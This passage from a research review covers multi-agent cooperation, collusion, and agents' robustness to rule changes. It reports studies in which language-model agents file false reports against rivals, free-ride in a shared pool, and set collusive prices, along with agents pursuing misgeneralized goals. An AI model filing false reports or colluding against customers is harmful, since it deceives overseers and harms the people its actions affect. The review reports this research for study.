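Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the code around it, such as code for memory and planning. The teams could practise on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios, with background players the teams had never seen.

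In "resident" games, copies of the submitted agent outnumbered the unfamiliar players, which tested whether the copies could keep cooperating when a few outsiders were present. In "visitor" games, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the other players' habits.

On a scale from the worst possible result (0) to the best (1), the average score was 0.426. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Scores dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion or following a convention. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher during development. This suggests they had fitted their agents to the practice games, but the evaluation changed the scenarios and the partners together, so it can't show which change lowered the scores.

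The organisers then had six agents, including the baseline, play against each other. The agent with the best Elo rating in the first round came last of the six by Elo, and fourth under three other scoring methods. The winner had been fourth in the first round. Some of this change may be noise, since only 24 points had separated first from fourth. Even so, the ranking from games with one set of partners poorly predicted the ranking with the next.

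The low scores are weak evidence about the strongest language models of late 2026. Gemma 2 was a small model even when the contest took place, and it sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer.

### One new member in a working group

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in a game where one player can decide the result. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability *p*. In an equal split, each player contributes 2 units a round (6 × 2 × 10 = 120).

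Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each paid almost exactly 2 units per round and reached the target in every game. When the researchers replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B tended to pay 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 118, short of the target. This is a familiar weakness of games with a known end.

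Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 usually paid slightly more than necessary and could still succeed when the same newcomer joined. One copy of Grok 4.20 overpaid so heavily that even five copies of Qwen3-235B succeeded in most games when grouped with it. The Gemini group's perfect record had hidden that it had no margin for error.

The models also adapted little, which their perfect results in self-play had not shown. Four of the five paid about as much when *p* was zero, and paying could protect nothing, as they did otherwise. In 1,000 games that each placed a model with five scripted partners, the models found the most profitable sequence of payments 186 times. In all 186 games, that sequence was the equal split they favoured anyway.

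Whether good conduct lasts also depends on which agents others imitate. In any one game, a player who pays less than the others ends up with more, whatever happens to the group. Huynh and colleagues used their measured payoffs to calculate what would happen if agents imitated higher earners. In a population of six, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that broke cooperation in the Gemini group. At *p* = 0.9, the resulting groups would reach the target 47% of the time, against 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 that mixed freely, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. There, agents also compete with players in other groups, so an agent that ruins its own group can fall behind them.

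Groups cope better when no single contribution is decisive. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve agents play in groups of four. Each agent had 10 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Each contributed token therefore returned only 0.4 to its contributor but 1.6 to the group as a whole.

Partway through, the researchers replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose idea of a proper contribution was half the prevailing one. When they did this after 20 rounds, the gap between newcomers and the rest almost closed within five rounds, but when they did it after only 10, some of the gap remained. This is encouraging, but the models were small and old (GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters). The standard instructions also told agents that they could adjust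 to what others gave and expected, so the experiment doesn't show what a newcomer with no interest in fitting in would do.

Muralidharan and colleagues cite *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) for the idea that good conduct should last as a population's make-up changes. That paper's own experiments start from a fixed mix, half good agents and half bad, and test whether enforcement can protect the good half. The agents competed as social-media marketers, chatbot services or fishing companies. All had written rules to follow and could report each other for breaking them. At first, any report removed its target from the game.

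Some of the bad agents were language models that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice or insecure code. This training didn't involve marketing, fishing or reporting. In the marketing and chatbot games, these agents filed false reports against their competitors, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game their reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for the agent that reported it. But agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports in that game too.

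Ye and Steinhardt then designed enforcement that tracks each agent's reliability and penalises repeated false reports increasingly heavily. Their best version removed good agents at half the rate of the original system while catching the same share of bad ones, although no design was best in every setting. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* makes the related argument that testers should evaluate a model together with the institution it works in, because individually aligned agents can still produce harmful results as a group.

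### Cooperation against customers

Sellers who keep prices high together are also cooperating, at their customers' expense. If new partners break up helpful cooperation, we might expect them to break up this kind too.

The best-known experiments come from the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, in the 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their simulated sellers set prices by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. Here the situation was the prices in the previous round. The sellers had no instruction to collude and could communicate only through prices.

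After hundreds of thousands of rounds, pairs of sellers typically earned profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually went back up. This threat of retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable. In the main version of the experiment, the profit figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

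These are self-play scores, since the sellers had learned together. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn tested sellers outside training in their 2022 paper *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices returned to the level of one-off competition. The sellers had overfitted to the rivals they trained with, much as the Hanabi agents had to their partners. This evidence suggests that harmful cooperation learned through joint training is about as fragile as helpful cooperation.

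That is only limited comfort for customers. Eschenbaum and his colleagues also found that collusion could survive the move to a new market if they restricted the strategies the sellers could learn. Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning similarly rule out strategies that only a training partner would understand. Research that helps agents cooperate with strangers could therefore help them collude with strangers. Real sellers can also keep learning after they meet, which gives them time to start colluding again.

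Whether a newcomer gains by breaking the pattern probably matters more than whether the pattern is good or bad. A stranger in Hanabi shares the team's goal and fails only because it hasn't learned the team's code. A new seller can profit by undercutting a cartel, at least until the others retaliate, just as Qwen3-235B kept 2 extra units by skipping its last payment. Some harm needs no cooperation, however. The false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's games worked against whoever was there, so a change of partners would not have stopped them.

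### Do language models already share conventions?

Hanabi agents start without any conventions and have to invent their own codes. Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so models from different companies have already learned conventions such as taking turns and splitting bills evenly. It is reasonable to expect language models to coordinate better with unfamiliar partners, and some evidence supports this.

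In Huynh and colleagues' game, four models from four companies could not discuss their choices, yet all contributed close to an equal share whenever there was any risk. Three of the four still contributed about the same after the researchers deleted the prompt's hint at an equal split. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the equal split may be a focal point, a choice that stands out to everybody without discussion. R3D2's results are consistent with this, since its network included a small language model and learned faster with that model's pretrained weights than with random ones.

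But a model that has learned a convention may not always follow it. Qwen3-235B followed the equal split in nine of ten rounds, and the group still failed. Models can also apply a convention where it makes no sense, as when they paid to prevent a loss that had no chance of happening.

Results from Hanabi are weak evidence against the objection. Sudhakar and colleagues had two general-purpose models play from a text description. GPT-4 lost all its lives in every game, which scores zero. OpenAI's o3-mini, given a detailed prompt, averaged 12 points, about half of what the specialised agents score. The evidence is weak because both models are now old, and a low score in a difficult game could come from poor planning as easily as from a failure to understand a partner.

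The objection therefore seems right that language models start out more alike than agents that learned from scratch, which should help most in tasks with one obvious convention. Cross-play tests are still needed, though, because a single Qwen3-235B was enough to end the Gemini group's perfect record.

Shared conventions may also make collusion easier. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without the long joint training that Q-learning needs. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. If rival firms buy the same model, each firm's pricing agent faces a near copy of itself, and customers lose the protection they had when separately trained agents failed to coordinate.

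## What happens when the rules change

An agent can fail when the rules change, even if its partners and opponents stay the same. The Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball show why good scores give little warning of this.

Suppose a tester initially thinks an agent is equally likely to follow the ball or the paddle. In ordinary Pong, the agent is about as likely to win either way, so the tester's odds stay at one to one even after a thousand wins.

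Inspecting an agent may not reveal whether it will cope with a changed game either. Importance maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choices. For one common type of Pong agent, they highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent is watching the right things. Blüml and colleagues tested this by overwriting the game's memory as it ran, so that the opponent's paddle stayed still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This change makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball, but DQN, a standard learning method from 2015, went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15.

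### Easier games, lower scores

Most of the study's changes did not make a game harder, so a large drop in score suggests that the agent relied on a shortcut. On a harder game, the added difficulty could explain the drop. The altered games come from a collection that *HackAtari* (2024) introduced with 50 variations and that had more than 224 a year later. The table gives scores before and after some of the changes for three methods that learn from screen pixels.

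| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent's paddle stays still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 to −15 | 18 to −15 | 9 to 6 |
| Boxing: agent's own boxer turns red | 92 to −2 | 99 to −1 | 94 to −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 to 4 | 391 to 4 | 303 to 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 to 475 | 1,406 to 1,158 | 11,514 to 8,252 |
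| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 to 19 | 13,525 to 0 | 6,244 to 0 |

For comparison, about 130 people each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played an altered version. Scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version added police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze. Because people always played the altered version last, practice probably inflated their gains somewhat, but it can't explain the gap between people who improved and agents whose scores dropped to zero.

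IMPALA held up best among the agents that learn from pixels, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Over a wider set of about 30 changes, its average stayed above that of expert human players. This is possible because an agent that starts at several times the human score can lose more than half its score and still finish ahead. But the average also includes games in which IMPALA scored nothing. Anyone who needs a minimum level of performance after a rule change should look at those games first.

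Some of the failures come from the form of the agents' input. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. As expected, colour changes barely affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still did. The best of them, which used small decision trees, lost about 20% of their performance overall.

### A wrong goal or a lost skill

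The Pong agent that follows the wrong paddle starts missing the ball. An agent can also fail while keeping its skill. In CoinRun, an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. For the 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often cleared the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

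Goal misgeneralization means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The training levels could not separate "get the coin" from "go right", just as ordinary Pong could not separate the ball from the paddle. *HackAtari* uses the term for shortcut learning in general, which seems too broad, because the two failures carry different risks. An agent that has lost its skill looks clumsy, and a supervisor has a fair chance of noticing. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can look fine until somebody checks what it is achieving. (Clumsiness can still be very dangerous, of course, if the agent is driving a car.)

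Scores alone often don't show whether an agent learned the wrong goal or lost the ability to play when the game changed. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her baby. Blüml and colleagues report that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue, and they treat this as a misaligned goal, but the agents were doing what the original game's scoring rewarded. When the enemies were removed, only the fruit and the baby could earn them points, and they scored almost nothing. They may not have been trying to reach the baby, or the emptier screen may have confused them so much that they could no longer climb. Somebody would have to watch them play to find out.

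Agents can also run into dangers they learned to avoid in training, even when the rules stay the same. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained DQN agents on five-by-five grids, each with one goal square and one lava square. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and touching the lava lost 1. The agents handled their training grids perfectly. On new grids, where only the layout differed, they sometimes walked into the lava, even after training on 1,000 layouts. They could have failed harmlessly by wandering until time ran out.

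Averaging the outputs of nine separately trained networks reduced these accidents, as did adding a second network trained to block dangerous moves. Averaging did not help much in a simplified CoinRun, where an agent that jumps badly cannot correct itself in mid-air and falls into lava several steps later. When the agents had trained on few levels, disagreement between the networks did help predict a fall one step ahead, so an agent could use it to call for help. These were small networks in toy worlds, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The study is still a useful warning that an agent punished for touching lava may learn only to avoid certain squares in certain pictures.

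### Monopoly with secret house rules

Nobody expected the agents in the Atari experiments to notice that anything had changed, but DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set that task in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the test as it stood around the end of 2020. An agent plays a series of Monopoly games against three programs that don't adapt. The organisers change something after a number of games that the agent's developers don't know in advance, and they keep the change for the rest of the series. The agent has to cope during play, with no break for retraining.

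In Monopoly, players buy properties and charge each other rent, and they can build houses only after buying every property of one colour. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, make up the blue group. If the organisers turn Boardwalk lime green, its owner can build there at once. Turning both properties lime green changes only how the board looks. Other changes, such as adding a third die, have less obvious effects. Boardwalk is two squares past Park Place, so a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk next with two dice, but no chance with three. The third die therefore lowers the expected income from owning both properties.

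An agent has to detect that something has changed, identify the change, and adapt its play. Teams in the programme got quite different results on each task.

Detection went well for some kinds of change. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) describes an agent that records the rules it has observed and raises an alarm when something doesn't fit them. It caught 73.8% of the hidden changes with no false alarms. The agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) caught between 32% and 90%, depending on the kind of change. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports detection rates of 100% in eight of nine categories and 80% in the other. The tests used different hidden changes,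 so the figures don't show whether detection improved over time.

Some of the misses in that last category involved rules that take effect only when a player does a particular thing. One altered rule required players to build evenly across a colour group, but it applied only to players who had completed the expensive green group, so an agent that never completed that group had nothing to detect. A change in what an agent is permitted to do could be even harder to detect, because a newly forbidden action may still work exactly as before.

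In an example from Thai and colleagues, a player with $500 pays the $50 fine to leave jail, so the agent expects a balance of $450 but sees $477. To identify the new fine, a logic program tries every amount from $1 to $500 and rules out those that don't match, which leaves $23. This works because the designers had written the fine into the program as a number that could vary. The agent's good results in the official test came from faster code that replaced the logic program, and the researchers give no separate figure for how often it identified a change correctly. Peng and colleagues had their agent learn its own model of the rules from 200 turns of play. The model soon predicted the next state of the board far better than guessing, but it never became fully accurate, and small errors can add up over a long game.

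The agent from Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did not win more often when it detected more of the rule changes. It won 76% of its games before any change. When the organisers made the hardest changes to the layout and colour groups, it detected only 32% of them and won 82% of its games. With the hardest new kinds of object or action, it detected 48% and won 29%, not much better than the 25% that four equal players would average. The best rival team won 43% in that category. The agent chose its moves with a formula that used many of the current rents and prices on the board. It could probably adapt to many changes without detecting them, but the formula did not account for new kinds of action.

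Peng and colleagues tested adaptation separately by raising the price of some properties to $1,499 or cutting rents to zero. Their agent's win rate against a single opponent fell from about 48% to 25%, then retraining brought it back to about 50%. The official test did not allow retraining. An ordinary learning agent without the rule model also recovered, but more slowly.

Thai and colleagues compared their agent with a copy that ignored changes. The adaptive version won more often for every kind of change, by 7 to 17 percentage points. The copy still won more than two-thirds of its games, so many of the changes can't have mattered much. Neither version modeled its opponents' strategies, so the agent could do well when the rules changed and still miss a change in how the other players behaved.

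### How many failures justify a switch

A single surprise may only be bad luck, and an agent that abandons a rule after every surprise will play badly where rules seldom change. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle in which they could calculate how long an agent should stick with the usual rule before abandoning it. The agent has to open a locked chest and has two tools, say a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of cases the rule has changed, and the key never works while the hammer always does.

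When the key fails, the agent can't see why. An ideal player would update with Bayes' rule. After *k* failures, the probability that the rule has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ).

One failure gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19), or 21%. A second raises this to 57% and a third to 87%.

Suppose the agent has one attempt left. The hammer works only if the rule has changed, while the key works 80% of the time if the rule hasn't changed and never if it has. After one failure, the hammer has a 21% chance of working and the key has a 63% chance. After two, the hammer's chance is 57% and the key's is about 35%. The hammer is the better choice once the probability of a rule change passes 44%, so an ideal agent tries the key twice and then switches.

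The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written records of such games. The player in those records switched tools with a probability equal to its current belief, and the models copied it closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning with a reward for each game won then made the models more decisive, and they chose the hammer 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. Because the key wins most games, this training could instead have taught them to keep using the key after repeated failures.

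This happened only where the models already tried the hammer often enough. In another set of records, most games came from a player who kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to help. Models learned to switch in 9 of 10 training runs with small groups of attempts when the records contained a switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, but in none of 90 runs when the rate was 1 in 232 or lower. In those 90 runs, training cut the models' already small chance of trying the hammer by a quarter to a half.

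This happens because the training method, GRPO, compares the reward for each attempt at a puzzle with the average for a group of attempts at the same puzzle. If one attempt in four wins, its reward is 0.75 above the average, and training makes its choices more likely. If all four fail, each reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them. When the lock has changed and the model never tries the hammer in time, every attempt fails, while training on ordinary locks keeps rewarding use of the key.

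The chance that a training run learns to switch depends on how many groups contain at least one attempt that switches in time and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability *q*, a group of *N* attempts contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. Adding up this probability over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers could calculate before training began. With about 10 expected successful groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With about 35, the chance was even, and with about 80, it was nine in ten.

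The count also explains why only 1 run in 10 learned to switch with attempts in groups of 256. Every standard run had 102,400 attempts, so groups of that size left only 400 puzzles. At a 5% rate of change, about 20 of those puzzles had a changed lock, so at most 20 or so groups could reward a switch. Showing the same 400 puzzles eight times each raised the success rate to 10 in 10. More practice also helped the models that had seen a switch in only 1 of 232 decisions. With four or eight times as much practice, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, almost exactly the number predicted from the count.

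In most runs, the model learned to switch tools on either all nine tested rules or none. In one run, the switching rate on one rule rose by 93 percentage points, although the model had never tried the alternative tool on that rule during training. This is encouraging, because the model seems to have learned something general about tools that stop working. But the all-or-none results also mean that two runs with the same settings can produce agents that behave in opposite ways when a rule changes.

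Those two agents would get nearly the same score on an ordinary test. The rules change in only 5% of the games, so never switching lowers an agent's win rate by at most 5 percentage points. To find the difference, a tester would have to score the games with rule changes separately.

The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. A lower learning rate, for example, doubled or tripled it. The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and the researchers could not yet repeat the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model because it did not play whole games reliably. Larger models trained in the same way should have the same limitation, since a method that compares attempts with each other can't reward an action that never appears among them. How often a large model already tries the right response to a changed rule is a separate question, and the answer probably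 depends on the kind of rule.

### Language models and invented rules

Large language models can learn during play, without retraining, from a record of what has happened so far. *Learn2Play Bench* tests this with games whose rules the player must discover, some of them contrary to common sense. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. Each agent plays each game five times, or ten if the game is difficult.

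Current models do this rather well. On a normalised scale, Claude Opus 5, working through Anthropic's Claude Code software, averaged 81.8 for its best score in each game and 62.3 over all attempts. The top human in each game averaged 84.3 for best score and 53.5 overall. The researchers chose that person afterwards, by best score, from 21 to 30 students, which favours the humans on that measure. People tried more varied strategies, while agents tended to settle on one that partly worked.

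The records of play contain failures at each of the steps that the Monopoly teams faced. In a game about guessing a king's tastes, GPT-5 Mini went on choosing dishes by their position on the menu and ignored the king's reactions. In a game about making gems, one agent tried a combination that failed and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. And in a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 stated the rules for housing guests correctly, then filled the rooms in an order that left a later guest with nowhere safe. (It planned ahead on its next attempt.)

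Some models also improved less between attempts when the characters or layout changed, even though the hidden rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the game repeated exactly, but by only 2.2 when these details changed. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 4.1 and 3.5. Weaker models sometimes remembered which choice had worked without figuring out why.

In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out scientific laws, some real and some altered, for instance by changing an exponent. Given four measurements chosen in advance, GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact formula for 66.7% of classical laws. Neither it nor the eight other models recovered the exact formula for any altered version of those laws.

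Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar knowledge interferes. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-6 Astra could still recognise altered laws. When the task supplied both formulas and asked which one held, it identified the altered law correctly 88.3% of the time, slightly more often than the real one. It had more difficulty finding the formula itself. The alterations often made the laws more complicated, and four measurements may be too few to determine them. The model also did worse on altered laws when the originals came from papers published too recently for it to have memorised, with 9.7% recovered against 20.8%.

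Requiring an exact formula is strict, because an agent can often act well with a good approximation. When any formula that predicted new cases accurately was accepted, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 65.3% of the altered recent laws if it was given eight measurements chosen in advance, but on only 30.6% if it had to choose up to eight experiments itself. An agent in a changed game usually has to choose its own experiments too.

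The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether they had understood the new law. When choosing its own experiments on altered recent laws, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.815 out of 1 for its explanations and 0.060 for its predictions. GPT-6 Astra graded the explanations, so the explanation score may be too high. Asking an agent for predictions and comparing them with what happens is a better way to check whether it has understood a rule change.

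## Learning guarantees when the game and the players keep changing

The Monopoly agents had to cope with secret house rules, but their opponents never changed how they played. In a market or on a road, the other players usually learn too. An agent that keeps learning after release needs an assurance about how well it will do as the rules and the other players change. Mathematicians have proved several such assurances and shown that some others are impossible.

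### Other learners as a moving environment

If the other players keep to fixed policies, even random ones, their choices follow the same odds every time a situation comes up. A learner can then treat them as part of the environment, and methods designed for one-player games work. Once the others start learning, those odds change, and the learner's past experience no longer matches how they play.

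*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning algorithms into five groups by how they handle other players whose behavior changes. Some ignore this change and assume that everyone else is fixed. Others forget, continually replacing old experience with new. A third group responds to a target model, a type of opponent the designer chose in advance, such as one who always tries to do the most harm. A fourth group learns a model of the opponent from play and rebuilds it when the opponent changes. The most elaborate algorithms use theory of mind, reasoning about an opponent who is reasoning about them.

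The survey uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how the first response fails. Suppose the opponent defects at random three-quarters of the time. The best reply is to always defect, and a learner soon learns this. Then the opponent switches to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move. If mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, a learner that keeps defecting now gets about 1 per round instead of the 3 it could get by cooperating.

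### Three kinds of regret

Regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what a benchmark would have earned in the same rounds. The usual benchmark is the single choice that, in hindsight, would have earned the most across all rounds. Several simple algorithms keep this regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the payoffs are. With 100 times as many rounds, the limit on total regret grows tenfold, and the limit on average regret per round falls to a tenth.

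Doing as well as the best single choice is a low standard when the game or the players change. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of a match and paper for the second. If the match lasts 1,000 rounds, the best single choice is paper, which wins 500 rounds and draws the rest. Switching from paper to scissors at half-time would win all 1,000.

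Dynamic regret uses that harder benchmark, the best choice in each round. Adaptive regret compares the learner, over any stretch of consecutive rounds, with the best single choice for that stretch, so good early rounds can't offset bad later ones. The table gives all three for this match, with adaptive regret taken over the worst stretch.

| How the learner plays | Points | Regret | Adaptive regret | Dynamic regret |
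|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, each option equally often (average) | 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Always paper | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Paper, then scissors from 50 rounds after half-time | 950 | −450 | 50 | 50 |

*Learning in Time-Varying Games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) points out that no learner can guarantee low dynamic regret when the game can change arbitrarily. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two options is worth 1 point and which is worth nothing. Any learner averages half a point a round, while the benchmark, the best option in each round, always scores 1, so the average gap stays at half a point a round however long the game lasts.

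Low adaptive regret can be achieved with AdaNormalHedge, the algorithm that Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) rely on in *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*. Its expected regret over any stretch of L rounds is at most C√(L ln(Nt)), where N is the number of choices, t is the round in which the stretch ends, C is a constant below 2, and each round's loss lies between 0 and 1. With ten choices, the bound over 10,000 rounds is under 0.07 a round. For the last 100 of those rounds, it can be as high as 0.68 a round, which is a very weak guarantee.

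Another weakness of every kind of regret is that the benchmark faces the moves the other players actually made, even if they would have played differently against it. Duvocelle and colleagues accept this for forecasting the weather but call it delicate in a game, where players react. A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat has no regret, because defecting was the best reply to each move. If defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points, mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 3, this learner earns 104 points in 100 rounds, while steady cooperation would have earned 300.

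### What a learner can secure in an unknown game

Unlike rock-paper-scissors, most games that matter take many steps. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that plays repeated episodes of a two-player zero-sum Markov game without knowing how one state leads to the next. The learner sees the current state and its own reward but never the opponent's actions, and the opponent may change policy in every episode.

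Such a learner can approach the minimax value, the average that perfect play would guarantee. The algorithm estimates what each state is worth, sets this estimate high for states it has rarely visited, and shifts towards actions that have done better. After K episodes, its total shortfall is at most about K^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the game. This bound does not depend on how many actions the opponent has. But progress may be slow, since cutting the average shortfall to a tenth can take about 1,000 times as many episodes. Unlike Cepheus, which had its floor before it played a hand, this learner approaches one gradually, and its mistakes along the way lower its results.

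Matching the best fixed policy in hindsight is far harder. Tian and colleagues use a game that works like a combination lock to prove that this can take on the order of 2^H episodes, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

In an illustrative game, a learner passes through a corridor of 30 rooms, each painted red or blue, with two doors leading onwards. One door keeps the learner on the winning path and the other takes it off for good. Each room has a fixed rule that determines the correct door from the colour. In room 7, for example, the rule might be left if red and right if blue, or the reverse. Before every episode, the opponent secretly draws a new random colour for each room on the winning path. A learner who has left the path sees the opposite of the colour drawn for each room, so the colours look equally random on and off the path. The learner finds out whether it has won only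 at the end, and it can't tell from a loss which door was the mistake.

With two possible rules for each of 30 rooms, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, and a failed episode eliminates only one. The best fixed policy has the right combination and wins every time. The poker researchers allowed 61 million hands for a lifetime, so at one episode per hand, trying every combination would take more than 17 lifetimes. With 60 rooms, a computer running a million episodes a second would need about 36,500 years. The formal bound holds up to a constant factor.

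The opponent in this game could always withhold the prize, so the minimax value is zero. A learner that never opens the lock still satisfies the guarantee of earning at least that value.

Liu and colleagues prove that a similar exponential barrier remains even when the learner sees every action the opponent takes. It applies even if the opponent keeps to one policy, as long as that policy can depend on everything that has happened in the episode. An opponent with a memory can act like an environment with hidden parts, which is already known to be intractable to learn in general. The barrier also holds when the opponent draws at random from a small set of policies that depend only on the current state.

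Regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode and the benchmark is the best policy that depends only on the current state. Even so, Liu and colleagues show that the computation can be infeasible.

These are worst cases, and a particular opponent may be as easy to exploit as the one who plays rock 500 times in a row. But they rule out a general guarantee that an agent can exploit any opponent it meets. They also limit what success in self-play can prove. Tian and colleagues note that self-play researchers use the stronger kind of regret, but they can do so because they control both players, and they lose that control when the agent faces an outside opponent.

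### When the payoffs change

The lock's rules were unknown but fixed. If the payoffs change from round to round, the equilibrium may move too, and players may not be able to follow it.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, give a guarantee for two players in a changing zero-sum game who both use optimistic gradient descent. This method moves a strategy in the direction that would have increased the payoff, assuming that the next payoffs will resemble the last. The gap in each round is the most that either player could gain by switching strategy. Over T rounds, the average gap is at most a constant times √((1 + V)/T), where V, the total variation, adds up how far the equilibrium moves and the squares of the changes in the payoffs.

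If the number of rounds grows a hundredfold and the total variation grows only tenfold, the bound on the average gap falls to about a third. If the variation grows as fast as the number of rounds, the bound never improves.

An equilibrium can also change sharply when the game barely changes. Suppose one option scores a thousandth of a point more than another in odd rounds and a thousandth less in even rounds. The equilibrium strategy switches options every round, though a player who never switches loses at most a thousandth of a point per round. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore let V track near-equilibria, which can stay the same between rounds, and add a term for how far they fall short of exact equilibria. The sum can be far smaller than V would be if it tracked exact equilibria.

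Duvocelle and colleagues study games with continuous choices, such as how much to bid for a share of computing time. Their results apply only when the players' combined incentives pull towards a single equilibrium. If the changing game settles into one of this kind, play converges to that game's equilibrium. If the game never settles, the average distance from the moving equilibrium still shrinks to zero, as long as the changes are slow enough and the pull is strong enough. Without such a pull, players with low regret can circle an equilibrium forever, even in a fixed zero-sum game.

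Convergence can also depend on details of the algorithm that make no difference in a fixed game. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines a game with two options per player in which all the payoffs change sign every round, so a player who wants to match the other in one round wants to differ in the next. Although the payoffs change, the equilibrium is always for each player to choose each option half the time.

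The two methods being compared both build on multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of options that have just had high payoffs. The optimistic version adds a forecast that assumes payoffs will change again as they last did. The extra-gradient version takes a trial step, then uses the payoffs there to take its real step from the original position. In a fixed zero-sum game, both converge to the equilibrium at the same rate.

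In the game that changes sign, extra-gradient still converges if its steps are small enough. Unless it starts at the equilibrium, the optimistic method drifts away from it, towards strategies that almost always pick one option. This is probably because its forecast has the wrong sign every time. Extra-gradient needs no forecast because it checks the current round's payoffs twice, which a player in a real market may not be able to do.

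*On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found this split in games where strategies can be numbers of any size. The gradient version of the optimistic method diverges exponentially fast whatever the step size, while its extra-gradient counterpart converges if its steps are small enough. Both methods converge with suitable step sizes when the changes to the game shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. A developer who tested the two methods only in a fixed game would have had no reason to prefer either.

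### When the players change

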